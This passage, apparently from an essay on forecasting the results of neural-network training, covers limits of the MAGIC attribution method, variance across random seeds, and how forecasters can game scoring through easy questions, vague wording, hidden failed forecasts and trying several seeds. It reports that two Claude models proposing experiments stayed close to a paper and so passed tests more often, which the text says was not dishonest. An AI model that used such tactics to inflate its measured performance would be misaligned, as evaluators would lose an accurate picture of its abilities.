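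A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so a method could get a perfect score with predictions that were all a thousand times too small. The rival methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, while MAGIC's were about right. MAGIC's scores decline as researchers remove more data, up to 20%, because the formula assumes that effects add up. The researchers also removed examples at random, whereas a company would more likely remove a selected group, such as every thumbs up for a false answer. That could take the network further from the original run than removing a random 1% does.

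Ilyas and Engstrom achieved this accuracy partly by keeping the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. For a new run with a new seed, the expected error has two parts:

expected squared error = (forecast − average over seeds)² + variance over seeds

If the assistant's rate of agreement varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a forecaster who knows the exact average will still have an expected squared error of 25. One whose estimate of the average is 3 points off will have 34. Without an estimate of the variance, a good forecaster can look worse than a poor one because the good forecaster's training recipe varies more between seeds.

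For each output it predicts, MAGIC also uses three to five times as much compute as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method intended to recover the predictions for many outputs at once.

### Gaming the score

Forecasters who know how the scoring works can raise their scores without knowing any more about networks, for instance by choosing easy questions. *rTaste* (2026) asked language models to propose small experiments based on a recent paper. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper than two smaller models did, and the tests they registered passed more often. They weren't being dishonest, but anyone judging by pass rate alone could have mistaken their caution for insight. Measuring gains over a baseline removes most of this advantage, because a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.97 to something that happens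 95% of the time gains only 0.03 bits when it happens. It also helps if someone else chooses the questions.

Vague wording lets a forecaster decide afterwards what the prediction meant, as with "something weirder" in the questionnaire about the mouse and the cheese. To limit this, an organiser can require the forecaster to submit the code that will score the prediction. If the wording still allows two readings, the organiser can score the one less favourable to the forecaster, which gives forecasters a reason to be clear.

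Unreported failures are harder to catch. A forecaster who privately makes ten forecasts, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck, has an 89% chance of at least one success to publish. A public repository shows when somebody made a prediction, but not how many others they kept private. *State of the field* quotes the view that lying about having predicted a result is akin to fabricating data, and hiding failed forecasts misleads readers in much the same way. A registry would need to list every planned training run with every forecast about it, and count missing results against the forecaster.

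Forecasters who control the training can still try several seeds and present a run that matches their prediction as the test. If an outcome appears in 30% of runs, someone who tries five seeds has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once. The registration should therefore name the seed, or someone with no stake in the forecast should do the training.
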